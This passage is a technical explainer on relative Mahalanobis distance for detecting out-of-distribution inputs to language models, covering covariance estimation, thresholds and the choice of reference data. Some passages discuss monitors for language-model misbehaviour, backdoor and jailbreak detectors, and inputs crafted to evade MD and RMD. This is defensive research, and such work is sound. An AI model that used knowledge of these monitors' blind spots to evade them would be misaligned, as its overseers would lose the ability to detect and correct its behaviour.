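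Opinions differ on whether to estimate the ratio with generative models or a binary classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) argues that if the density ratio is the goal, there is no need to train complex generative models, because a binary classifier can estimate it directly. But when Ren and colleagues trained a binary classifier in 2019 to separate the original data from the corrupted copies, it reached an AUROC of only 0.455 on clothing against digits and 0.635 on DNA, compared with 0.994 and 0.755 for the ratio of two generative models. They suggest that the classifier learned to detect the corruption itself, which does not help with real OOD inputs. The 2022 work on summarisation and translation used real web text as the second group instead of corrupted copies, and the classifier was often better than RMD.

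A linear score can also rate a point far from the task data as in-domain. Suppose that, in one dimension, both variances are 1, the task mean is 0 and the reference mean is 4. Then RMD = x² − (x − 4)² = 8x − 16. The task mean correctly scores lower (−16) than the reference mean (+16). But a point at −10 scores −96, because it lies on the side away from the reference. It therefore looks more in-domain than a typical input, even though it is ten standard deviations from the task mean. Logistic regression has the same problem, and RMD can have it even when no direction has a negative weight.

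### The mixture-model interpretation

A Bayesian approach also leads to pooled-class RMD. Linderman and colleagues start from a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes data as a collection of clusters and always assigns some probability to the next point belonging to a new cluster. They detect OOD inputs by calculating that probability.

In the basic Gaussian version, each known class is a cluster, and all clusters have the same covariance Σ. The cluster means follow a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance S. A point from an unseen class varies because the class mean is unknown and because points vary within the class, so its density is a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance S + Σ. For a known class with plenty of training data, the class mean is almost certain, so the covariance is close to Σ.

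Linderman and colleagues prove two results. The first holds for any mixture of this type, Gaussian or not. If there are K classes with N training points each, the log-odds that z belongs to a known class are

log [r₁(z) + … + r_K(z)] − log(α/N)

Here r_k(z) is the density of z under class k divided by its density under an unseen class, and α controls the prior probability of a new class. The first term is a score and the second is a threshold.

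The second result relates this score to RMD when the classes are large enough and their means are spread widely enough compared with the variation inside each class. With high probability, the score then differs from −½ (RMD − c) by at most log K plus a small error. The expression −½ (RMD − c) is the log-likelihood ratio derived above, with its sign reversed because the mixture score measures how in-domain a point is. The log K appears because RMD uses only the best-fitting class, while the mixture adds up the evidence from all of them, which Linderman and colleagues consider an advantage. With ten equally plausible classes, the gap is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

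The condition on the spread is hard to meet. The proof requires the pooled covariance to be much larger than the within-class covariance in every direction, but the two are equal wherever the classes have the same mean. A 512-dimensional embedding with 100 classes has at least 413 such directions, so the second result doesn't strictly apply to the paper's CIFAR experiments.

There is a simpler reason for the two scores to agree on those datasets. For CIFAR, Linderman and colleagues set S to the covariance of the class means. The covariance for an unseen class, S + Σ, is then exactly the pooled covariance in RMD. For ImageNet they set S to the covariance of all the data, which includes the within-class variation a second time. The AUROCs match this account:

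| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Pooled-class RMD | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Mixture, one shared covariance | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.927 |
| Mixture, scaled variances per class | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

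With a shared covariance, the mixture and RMD are practically identical on CIFAR and differ slightly on ImageNet. The last row is a new model that gives each class its own variances and a factor that scales them all together. Linderman and colleagues added the factor because a class with a larger variance than average in one coordinate tended to have larger variances in the others too. The model had the best near-shift result on ImageNet but did worse than RMD everywhere else in the table. It was also less accurate at classifying in-domain ImageNet images (76.5% against 80.4%). In two-dimensional simulations with only 20 training points per class, models with separate covariances did considerably better than RMD when the classes differed in shape.

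Neither result applies to a reference Gaussian fitted to separate data, but the mixture suggests a way to remove negative weights. Its density for unseen classes has covariance S + Σ, so it is always at least as wide as the density for a known class. One could imitate this by adding the task covariance to the reference covariance before computing the second distance. In the one-dimensional example with variances of 4 and 1, the reference variance would become 5, and the point at 10 would score 25 − 100/5 = 5 instead of −75. Cancellation would be weaker, however, because a direction in which the task and general text vary equally would keep half its weight instead of losing all of it. Whether the change would improve detection on real text has to be tested.

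## Fitting the score on language-model embeddings and setting a threshold

In 2022, Ren and colleagues fitted four Gaussians: a task and a reference Gaussian for inputs, and another pair for outputs. Their summariser and translator were encoder–decoder models, in which an encoder processes the whole input and a decoder then writes the output token by token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the encoder on the task's training inputs and average its final-layer token vectors, which gives one embedding per input. Run the decoder on the human-written outputs and average its final-layer vectors in the same way.
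2. Compute the mean and covariance of each set of embeddings. These are the task Gaussians.
3. Run the encoder on the reference texts, let the model write an output for each one, and average the vectors as before.
4. Compute the mean and covariance of these two sets. These are the reference Gaussians.
5. For a new input, subtract its MD to the reference Gaussian from its MD to the task Gaussian. After the model has written its output, do the same with the output embedding.

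The summarisation experiments used 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 web pages from C4. The translation experiments used 100,000 sentence pairs from the training set and 100,000 from ParaCrawl.

The reference Gaussian for outputs is fitted to the model's own summaries, partly because web pages don't come with summaries and human-written ones would be hard to obtain. The model may also write worse summaries of unfamiliar pages, which would increase the contrast with the human-written summaries used to fit the task Gaussian. Because the task Gaussian describes human writing and every output scored in use comes from the model, even a good summary of a BBC article may look slightly unusual. The threshold for output scores therefore has to be set using generated summaries.

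The input score, unlike the output score, is available before the model generates any text, so a system can use it to reject an input without running generation.

Both scores need little memory and computation. With the summariser's 1,024-dimensional embeddings, each Gaussian has 1,024 numbers for the mean and about 1.05 million for the inverse covariance. These take 4.2 megabytes in single precision, so the input score needs 8.4 megabytes and all four Gaussians need 17. Computing one distance takes about 1.05 million multiplications, and an input score takes twice that. A 16-layer encoder of the same width needs roughly 200 million multiplications per token, so scoring a whole article takes about 1% as much computation as encoding one of its tokens. Most of the computation happens earlier, when running the model on 20,000 texts and generating 10,000 summaries. Storage grows with the square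 of the dimension, so a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings needs 134 megabytes for the input score.

### Choosing an embedding in a decoder-only model

Most current language models have no encoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the continuation, and each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with such models but did not test it. The formula stays the same, but applying it requires choosing which tokens' vectors to use and which layer to take them from.

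Averaging is less natural for a prompt here, because the vectors of early tokens contain no information about the text that follows. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave image captions to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and checked whether captions of similar images received similar embeddings. Averaging over the prompt was no better than taking a single token near its end. Averaging over 128 generated tokens was better than taking any one of them, and agreement with the images was 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the averaged prompt. This suggests using an average for outputs and a late token for prompts, although the experiment measured similarity of meaning, not OOD detection.

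A fixed instruction in front of every text also distorts averaged embeddings. Its tokens come first, so their vectors are the same every time and pull the average towards a constant point. A 50-token instruction makes up half of the average for a 50-token request but only a tenth for a 450-token one, so the embedding depends partly on the request's length. Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the average avoids this.

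There is no standard choice of layer. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores for language models, averages the last layer by default, according to the documentation of its *lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.embeddings* module. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unfamiliar prompts, averages the second-to-last layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the change in the last token's vector from each layer to the next. It combines all layers because the most useful ones differed between models. For detecting backdoors, the most useful layers were in the middle of Llama-3 but near the end of Gemma-2.

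*TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, picks its eight layers by testing them on known jailbreaks. A detector of unforeseen shifts has no such examples. One could choose the layer that best separates a few artificial shifts from the task data, but it may not be the best layer for the shift that actually occurs. The task data, reference data and new inputs all need the same layer, the same way of combining tokens and the same prompt template, or the score will partly reflect differences in processing.

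### How many examples the covariance needs

A covariance matrix estimated from too few examples makes new in-domain inputs look unusual, because MD divides by the estimated variances. Underestimating a variance inflates the distance more than overestimating it by the same amount reduces it. Suppose a direction has a true variance of 1, and two different samples of the data give estimates of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates are right on average, but dividing by them multiplies squared deviations by 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

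For Gaussian data with d dimensions and n examples, where n is comfortably larger than d, the average MD of a new in-domain input is approximately

d × n / (n − d)

The translation model had 512 dimensions and 100,000 examples, so the inflation was about 0.5%. With the summariser's 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 examples, it is about 11%. With the same number of dimensions but 2,000 examples, distances roughly double, and with 1,100 they are more than 14 times too large.

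The examples used for fitting don't show this problem. Their average MD is almost exactly d, whatever the sample size, because the covariance was computed from those same examples. With 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 examples, they average 1,024, and 5% of them exceed about 1,095. New in-domain inputs average 1,141, and a threshold of 1,095, chosen from the training scores to give 5% false alarms, would flag about 80% of them.

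Subtracting the reference distance does not solve this, because the task's training examples were used to fit only one of the two Gaussians. In the earlier example, with a task variance of 1 and a reference variance of 1.1 in each of 1,024 dimensions, the average in-domain RMD was 93 when the variances were known exactly. If both Gaussians are estimated from 10,000 examples, the task's training examples average −13 and new in-domain inputs average 104.

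It also helps to use equally many task and reference examples, as Ren and colleagues did, because both distances then grow by the same factor on average. With 2,000 task examples and 100,000 reference examples, the task distance doubles while the reference distance grows by only 1%. Directions in which task and general text vary equally then keep about half their weight instead of cancelling, which moves the score back towards plain MD. If task data are scarce, collecting far more reference data can make the subtraction less effective.

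### Fewer examples than dimensions

With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Once their mean is subtracted, n examples span at most n − 1 directions, and the estimated variance in all other directions is zero. Software usually makes the matrix invertible by adding a small constant ε to every variance, which is a form of regularisation. A deviation of 0.01 in one of the zero-variance directions then adds 0.0001/ε to the distance, which is 100 if ε is 10⁻⁶ and 0.001 if ε is 0.1. If there are thousands of such directions, the score depends largely on ε.

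In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) reserved 1,000 training examples per dataset for methods such as MD and RMD. They tested these methods on Mistral 7B, which has 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and on the wider Stable LM 2 12B. With so few examples, at least 3,097 of Mistral's embedding directions had no estimated variance. Both scores predicted bad outputs poorly in the benchmark, and the small sample may be part of the reason.

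LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* chooses ε automatically. It tries 10⁻¹⁵, then 10⁻¹⁴, and so on up to 0.1, stopping as soon as the covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In exact arithmetic a covariance matrix never has negative eigenvalues, but rounding can push those that should be zero slightly below it. With too few examples, ε therefore depends on rounding errors rather than on any property of the text.

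For RMD, the code sets ε separately for the two Gaussians. If ε is 10⁻⁷ for the task and 10⁻⁶ for the reference, a deviation of 0.01 in a direction in which neither sample varies adds 1,000 to the squared task distance and 100 to the squared reference distance. RMD then rises by 900 only because the two ε values differ.

Estimating a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix takes more than 1,000 examples. According to LM-Polygraph's *Dataset-Specific Normalization Configurations*, the default of 1,000 task examples and 1,000 C4 texts "works well for most tasks", but that advice is about rescaling uncertainty scores, for which 1,000 examples may well be enough.

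Other libraries drop the problematic directions. The Python library *detectors* uses a pseudoinverse, which gives directions without variance a weight of zero. Seldon's *alibi_detect.od.pytorch.mahalanobis* discards directions with a variance below 10⁻⁶ by default. This prevents huge scores, but an input can then deviate arbitrarily far in a discarded direction without being noticed. In Podolskiy and colleagues' dialogue system, the directions in which supported requests hardly varied were the ones that revealed unsupported requests.

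The effect of a fixed constant such as 10⁻⁶ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding is rescaled to length 1, as Müller and Hein recommend for image models, the coordinate variances sum to at most 1. In 1,024 dimensions they then average less than 0.001, so a constant that was negligible before may be larger than many of the variances.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a more principled repair. It mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that has the same variance v in every direction:

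Σ′ = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average of the estimated variances, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Unobserved directions get a variance of αv, which adapts to the scale of the embeddings. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested plain MD on dialogue systems that had only five or ten example requests per intent. They used fine-tuned RoBERTa embeddings, which have 768 dimensions. To find out whether the embeddings or the covariance limited detection, they fine-tuned the model on 60 requests from the ROSTD dataset, five per intent, and then computed the covariance from different numbers of requests. The AUROC rose from 0.850 with the same 60 requests to 0.989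 with about 30,000, close to the 0.998 of a model fine-tuned on all the data. The 60 requests were therefore enough to train useful embeddings but too few to estimate the covariance well.

Most of the improvement came from the first 400 requests, even though 400 is fewer than 768. A fine-tuned classifier's embeddings vary mainly in a few directions, so fewer examples may be enough to describe them. This may not hold for a summariser or a general-purpose model.

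In practice the 30,000 requests would not be available, so Talur and colleagues compared ways of estimating the covariance from only a few examples. In the table, "uncorrected" is the usual estimate, with a pseudoinverse where necessary, "diagonal" keeps only the variance of each coordinate, and "shrinkage" uses α = 0.1. The values are AUROCs averaged over 20 random training sets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Uncorrected MD | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Softmax confidence |
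|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.953 |

When there are few examples, MD does much worse than softmax confidence without shrinkage and slightly better with it. Shrinkage makes no difference once there are twice as many examples as dimensions. Ledoit–Wolf was always within about 0.001 of the fixed α. The diagonal version did nearly as well, although it ignores correlations between coordinates. It needs only one variance per coordinate, so it suits large models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses it for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B. *TrajGuard* instead projects the vectors onto a smaller number of high-variance directions and then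 shrinks the covariance.

When the data are plentiful, shrinkage can do harm by making the MD less sensitive to deviations in low-variance directions. For example, if a direction has a variance of 0.01 in a space where the average variance is 1, a deviation of six standard deviations adds 36 to the MD. With α = 0.1, the variance in that direction becomes 0.109 and the same deviation adds only 3.3. Ledoit–Wolf is a safer default than a fixed α because it tends to shrink less as the number of examples grows. Talur and colleagues did not test RMD, and shrinking its two covariance matrices by different amounts might disrupt the cancellation between them.

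### Squared distances and square roots

Published scores called RMD do not always use the same formula. The code in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* cites Ren and colleagues, but it takes the square root of each distance before subtracting, whereas they subtract the squared distances. The result is no longer a likelihood ratio. If a is the squared distance to the task Gaussian and b the squared distance to the reference Gaussian, then

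√a − √b = (a − b) / (√a + √b)

The difference between the square roots of the two squared distances equals RMD divided by the sum of those roots, so for the same RMD it shrinks as the distances grow. For example, an input with squared distances of 1,100 and 1,000 and another with 200 and 100 both have an RMD of 100, so the evidence that they are OOD is equally strong. But the differences between their roots are 1.5 and 4.1.

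Taking square roots of the distances before subtracting can reverse the ranking. An input with squared distances of 1,300 and 1,000 has an RMD of 300, and one with 200 and 50 has an RMD of 150. With square roots, the first scores 4.4 and the second 7.1.

This matters less for ordinary inputs in high dimensions, because most distances are similar and the denominator hardly varies. In 1,024 dimensions, it is usually around 64. The two versions differ most on inputs far from both Gaussians, where the root version reduces the score. That might help or hurt detection, depending on the data, but results and thresholds for one version don't carry over to the other.

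LM-Polygraph also has an option that rescales its scores to a range from 0 to 1 and reverses their direction, so that high values mean in-domain. The rescaling uses the largest and smallest scores so far, so the same input can get a different value after a more extreme score widens the range. The option is off by default and should stay off when the threshold is fixed.

pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd* subtracts squared distances, but it implements the pooled-class version for classifiers, so it doesn't accept a separate reference dataset. It also computes the pooled covariance as a sum over the training examples without dividing by their number, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* does the same for the class covariance. With 10,000 examples, an ordinary MD of 1,024 becomes about 0.1. Both distances shrink by the same factor, so the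 ranking is practically unaffected, but a threshold from another program would be useless.

A simple test reveals such differences in any library. After fitting to a few thousand examples from a 10-dimensional standard Gaussian, the average squared MD of new points from the same distribution should be close to 10. An average near 3 indicates that the library returns the square root, and a tiny average indicates that it doesn't divide the covariance by the number of examples.

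### Setting the threshold

The offset in the likelihood ratio, the inflation from small samples, regularisation and software quirks all change the scale of the score. A threshold taken from held-out in-domain data adjusts for all of them. One sets aside some in-domain inputs before fitting, scores them exactly as the system will score new inputs, and picks the value that only a chosen share of their scores exceeds. For output scores, the model generates the outputs for the held-out inputs.

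With 1,000 held-out scores in ascending order and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 951st score. A new in-domain input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 50/1,001, just under 5%. This calculation only assumes that future in-domain inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it holds even if the embeddings aren't Gaussian or the covariance is inaccurate. A poor covariance will reduce the number of OOD inputs caught, but it won't increase the false alarms.

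The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. For any one set of 1,000 examples, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so it will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 200 examples, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. Strict thresholds need more data because they depend on only a few extreme scores. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold for monitors that flag misbehaviour by language models, set so that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceed it. The test set contains 2,160 of these conversations, so about 22 determine the threshold.

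When there are too few examples to set any aside, leave-one-out calibration is an option, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does. Each example is scored with a detector fitted to all the others, which removes the advantage of being scored by a detector fitted to that same example. Any change to the model changes the embeddings, so the Gaussians and the threshold have to be recomputed.

Setting the threshold on held-out data controls the false-alarm rate, but estimating how many OOD inputs the detector will catch requires examples of the expected shifts. Inputs crafted to evade detection are a separate problem. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed, using image models, that such inputs can defeat both MD and RMD.

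### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them OOD, and its detector catches 80% of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 OOD requests and 495 of the 9,900 in-domain requests, so only 80 of the 575 alerts are correct, or about one in seven.

This is not a weak detector. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.96. Under the same assumption, stricter thresholds would give the following results:

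| False-alarm rate | OOD requests caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 of 100 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27 of 100 | 10 | 73% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alert. If the system only adds a warning to a summary, 495 unnecessary warnings may be acceptable. If a person has to read every flagged request, the threshold in the second row saves about 420 readings but misses 24 more OOD requests. The proportion of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate. If 20% of the requests were OOD, the original 5% threshold would produce 1,600 correct alerts and 400 false ones.

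Even a correct alert does not mean that the model's answer is bad. Feng and colleagues include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark, and a perfect OOD detector would flag all of them. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that these no longer count as OOD. With RMD, this requires adding their embeddings to the task data and refitting the task Gaussian, but not retraining the model. However, a single Gaussian fitted to both English and Swahili conversations will be wider than one fitted to English alone, and may miss other shifts.

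## Choosing the reference data

For their 2022 experiments, Ren and colleagues wanted the reference data to be "as general as possible", so they used C4 documents for summarisation and ParaCrawl sentence pairs for translation. Work on large language models has mostly kept C4. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as the example of a background dataset, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits the reference Gaussian to just one of C4's 1,024 files.

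C4 is less neutral than it may seem. It started as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), its makers then removed lines with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation, documents with fewer than five sentences, and any document containing a word from a list of obscene terms. They also dropped documents that a language detector did not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes the training data of a language model for finance, notes that patents make up a large share of what is left.

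C4 therefore contains few chat messages, little abuse and hardly any text in languages other than English. These gaps don't necessarily hurt detection. RMD with C4 separated casual dialogues from BBC articles almost perfectly, because plain MD already came close. But C4 also exists in a version without the word-list filter, which is probably a better match for a service that expects abusive messages.

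The reference data can also be too general. Suppose the task variance in some direction is 1 and the reference variance is 2, so the subtraction leaves half of any squared deviation. If we replace 5% of the reference with source code whose embeddings lie 20 away in that direction, the reference variance rises to about 21. The subtraction then leaves 95% of a squared deviation, so the score in that direction is almost plain MD. Adding the code brings no benefit, because with the original reference a piece of code would already have scored 400 − 200 = 200 in that direction, far above any ordinary input.

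A single Gaussian also fits a very mixed collection badly. *Rainproof* (2022) plotted the encoder embeddings of translation models and found several clusters, whereas MD assumes one. Reference data that covers the inputs a service might plausibly receive is safer than data meant to cover everything.

### Documents or sentences

Ren and colleagues used different references for the two tasks because the summariser takes whole documents as input, while the translator takes single sentences. Length matters because an embedding is an average over tokens, and averages over more tokens vary less.

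Suppose that in one direction the token vectors within a text vary independently with a variance of 1. Differences in topic between texts add 0.01 to the variance for task text and 0.04 for general text. The average over a 20-token sentence then has a variance of 0.01 + 1/20 = 0.06 for task text and 0.04 + 1/20 = 0.09 for general text. The weight of this direction in RMD is 1 − 0.06/0.09 = 0.33, so a third of a squared deviation remains after the subtraction.

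With 500-token documents as the reference for the same translator, the reference variance drops to 0.04 + 1/500 = 0.042. The weight becomes 1 − 0.06/0.042 = −0.43, so the further a sentence deviates from the task in this direction, the more in-domain it looks. General text varies more than the task data in this direction, but averaging over long documents hides the difference.

Using sentences as the reference for a summariser of 500-token articles is the opposite mistake, and a milder one. The reference varies too much, so subtracting its score cancels too little. In a direction where topics add 0.01 to both variances, the weight should be zero, but it is 1 − 0.012/0.06 = 0.8. Real token vectors within a text are correlated, which makes both effects smaller but doesn't reverse them.

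The same reasoning applies to a chat assistant whose users write requests of 10 to 300 tokens. Whole web pages are a poor reference for these requests, but one can cut C4 into passages with the same distribution of lengths and put them through the same prompt template.

### ParaCrawl against C4 sentences

Any English sentences can be used to fit the reference, because the reference Gaussian for outputs is fitted to the model's own translations and not to the French half of ParaCrawl. Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by splitting C4 documents into sentences, refitting the reference Gaussians and repeating the translation experiment. The table gives the AUROC of the input scores. The in-domain data come from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual machine translation workshop.

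| Test set | MD | RMD, ParaCrawl | RMD, C4 sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (newstest2014) | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.833 | +0.035 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.916 | +0.050 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.911 | +0.048 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.269 | −0.120 |
| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.811 | −0.029 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.954 | −0.003 |
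| IT | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.924 | −0.035 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.985 | +0.016 |
| Reddit comments (MTNT) | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.953 | +0.010 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that the method is "robust to the choice of background data". That is a fair conclusion for eight of the nine test sets. On those, swapping one reference for the other changes the AUROC by at most 0.05, whereas subtracting either one improves on plain MD by at least 0.069.

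But two of their supporting statements are too strong. They write that both references rank the datasets in the same order, but IT falls from second place to fourth, and the medical and newstest2014 sets change places. Of the 36 pairs of datasets, 33 keep their order. They also write that C4 does slightly better on every set except medical, Koran and IT, but it also does worse on law, and its largest drop is there.

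A small change in AUROC can also matter when the value is close to 1. For IT, the share of pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order nearly doubles, from 4.1% to 7.6%.

The binary-classifier score shows a similar pattern. The swap lowers its AUROC on law inputs from 0.485 to 0.285 and changes its AUROC on every other test set by no more than 0.037.

The experiment is also an easy test of robustness, since both references are broad web collections that use the same unit of text. It did not test a narrow reference, such as the pages of a single site, or whole documents as the reference for a translation model. Ren and colleagues did not report swapping the reference data for summarisation.

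### Why law looks more in-domain than the training data

Law is the only test set on which the subtraction makes detection worse. Plain MD performs at chance there, so law sentences are about as far from the task Gaussian as held-out in-domain sentences are. RMD falls below chance, so law sentences must be further from the reference Gaussian than the in-domain sentences are.

Suppose an average in-domain sentence has an MD of 512 to the task Gaussian and 450 to the reference Gaussian, while an average law sentence has MDs of 512 and 480. Their RMDs are 62 and 32, so the law sentence looks more in-domain. Inputs that are normal for the task but unusual for the web get the lowest scores. The lower AUROC with C4 suggests that legal language is more unusual in C4 than in ParaCrawl.

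Legal language is probably normal for this task because the training data includes plenty of official prose. The organisers' page for the WMT15 translation task lists about 50 million words per language from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and only 3 million from news commentary, along with text from the web.

Ren and colleagues measured the overlap by taking 1,000 examples from each dataset and counting how many of the distinct words and phrases in them also occur in the in-domain data. Law shares 48.8% of its single words, more than the held-out in-domain sentences (45.4%). Longer sequences are better evidence, since many kinds of text share single words. Law shares 1.1% of its four-word sequences, close to the 1.3% for held-out sentences, and no other test set shares more than 0.5%.

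The model also translates law better than anything else. On BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, law scores 0.781 and held-out in-domain sentences score 0.674. If the detector is meant to protect users from bad translations, it should let law through. Doing so counts as an error only because law was labeled "OOD" for coming from a separate collection, and the overlap makes that label doubtful.

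RMD doesn't always follow translation quality. The model also translates newstest2014 better than held-out in-domain sentences (0.731), yet RMD tends to rank newstest2014 as more OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Legal text passes because its embeddings resemble the training data more than they resemble web text. Someone who must exclude legal text for another reason, such as liability, can't rely on RMD.

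### What other references assume

Andi Zhang and colleagues, in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, call a reference distribution an OOD proxy, because it stands in for the unknown distribution of OOD inputs. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test if both of its densities are exactly right. Choosing a reference, for such a ratio or for RMD, therefore means making an assumption about the inputs to catch. Besides general text, researchers have tried several others:

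| Reference | Assumption about the inputs to catch |
|---|---|
| General web text | They vary about as much as web text does |
| The task's own data, ignoring class labels | They differ from known classes in the directions in which those classes differ from each other |
| Corrupted or random text | They use similar words but lack the task's specific patterns |
| The base language model | They are natural language |
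| Known harmful inputs | They resemble harmful inputs that someone has already collected |

In 2021, Ren and colleagues used the task's own pooled data as the reference, calling it "a good proxy for the background distribution". This requires no extra data collection, but the pooled data contains no information about other domains. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also fits RMD on data from the task itself, to predict when a vision–language model will click on the wrong part of a screen. Across four models and four datasets, RMD reached AUROCs between 0.681 and 0.863, and plain MD between 0.386 and 0.581. But the examples for fitting and testing always came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that a reference fitted on the task's own data can detect a shift.

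Podolskiy and colleagues warn that a background model trained on corrupted text can still learn the meaning of the original data, in which case the subtraction removes part of what it should preserve. They also found that training such a model on text gave very variable results, which they attribute to the large vocabulary. In 2020, Gangal and colleagues had corrupted the text more heavily, training the background model on random combinations of words.

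### A base model as the reference

Andi Zhang and colleagues replace the random words with a pre-trained language model. They fine-tune the model on in-domain text and score a new text x by

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The score is high when fine-tuning has done little to make the text more probable. This method doesn't need a separate reference dataset because the base model's training data serve that purpose. However, both models have to process every input, whereas RMD needs only one model.

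The ratio corrects some failures of plain likelihood. When newsgroup posts were the in-domain data and film-review sentences were OOD, the likelihood under a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model had an AUROC of 0.008. The newsgroup posts are much longer, and longer texts tend to have lower probability whatever their topic. Dividing by the base model's probability raised the AUROC to 1.000.

On CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, the ratio reached 0.917, compared with 0.883 for the method of Gangal and colleagues. Part of that gain may come from the far larger network rather than the better reference. MD with class labels did better than either, at 0.982.

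The assumption about OOD inputs is wrong for spam. Andi Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. They then repeated the test with a reference model they had fine-tuned on spam.

| Spam dataset | Likelihood alone | Ratio to the base model | Ratio to a model tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
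| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The base model is an excellent reference for Enron emails, but it makes detection worse for text messages. The paper's explanation is that spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, so their messages don't resemble the natural language that the base model represents. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so dividing one likelihood by the other cancels evidence that the likelihood alone would have used. The larger 13-billion-parameter model did even worse on text messages, at 0.810. RMD with C4 could fail in the same way on garbled text, encoded text or anything else that is rare both in the task data and on the web.

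Short inputs were another problem for the ratio. When the in-domain data were competition mathematics problems and the OOD inputs were yes-or-no questions on general topics, the ratio computed from the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130. Having the fine-tuned model answer the question first and scoring only the answer raised the AUROC to 0.614. Scoring the answer alone was the only variant that stayed above chance in every test of this kind that the paper discusses.

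### Known harmful inputs as the reference

The last column of the spam table is nearly perfect because the reference data is the kind of text the detector is meant to catch. Representational contrastive scoring, a method for detecting jailbreaks of vision–language models, similarly compares an input with both known harmful examples and harmless ones. Plain MD can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on a new topic, because both are far from the task data. Adding harmful examples helps because only the harmful request should be close to them.

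However, a detector with a harmful reference depends on which harmful examples were collected. The spam used for tuning and the spam used for testing came from the same datasets, so the near-perfect AUROCs are weak evidence that the detector would catch next year's spam. If the harmless data lies between a new kind of attack and the known attacks, the new attack can get a lower relative score than an ordinary request. A harmful reference is therefore worth adding to a general one, with a separate threshold for each score, but replacing the general reference with it is risky.

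### Testing a reference before relying on it

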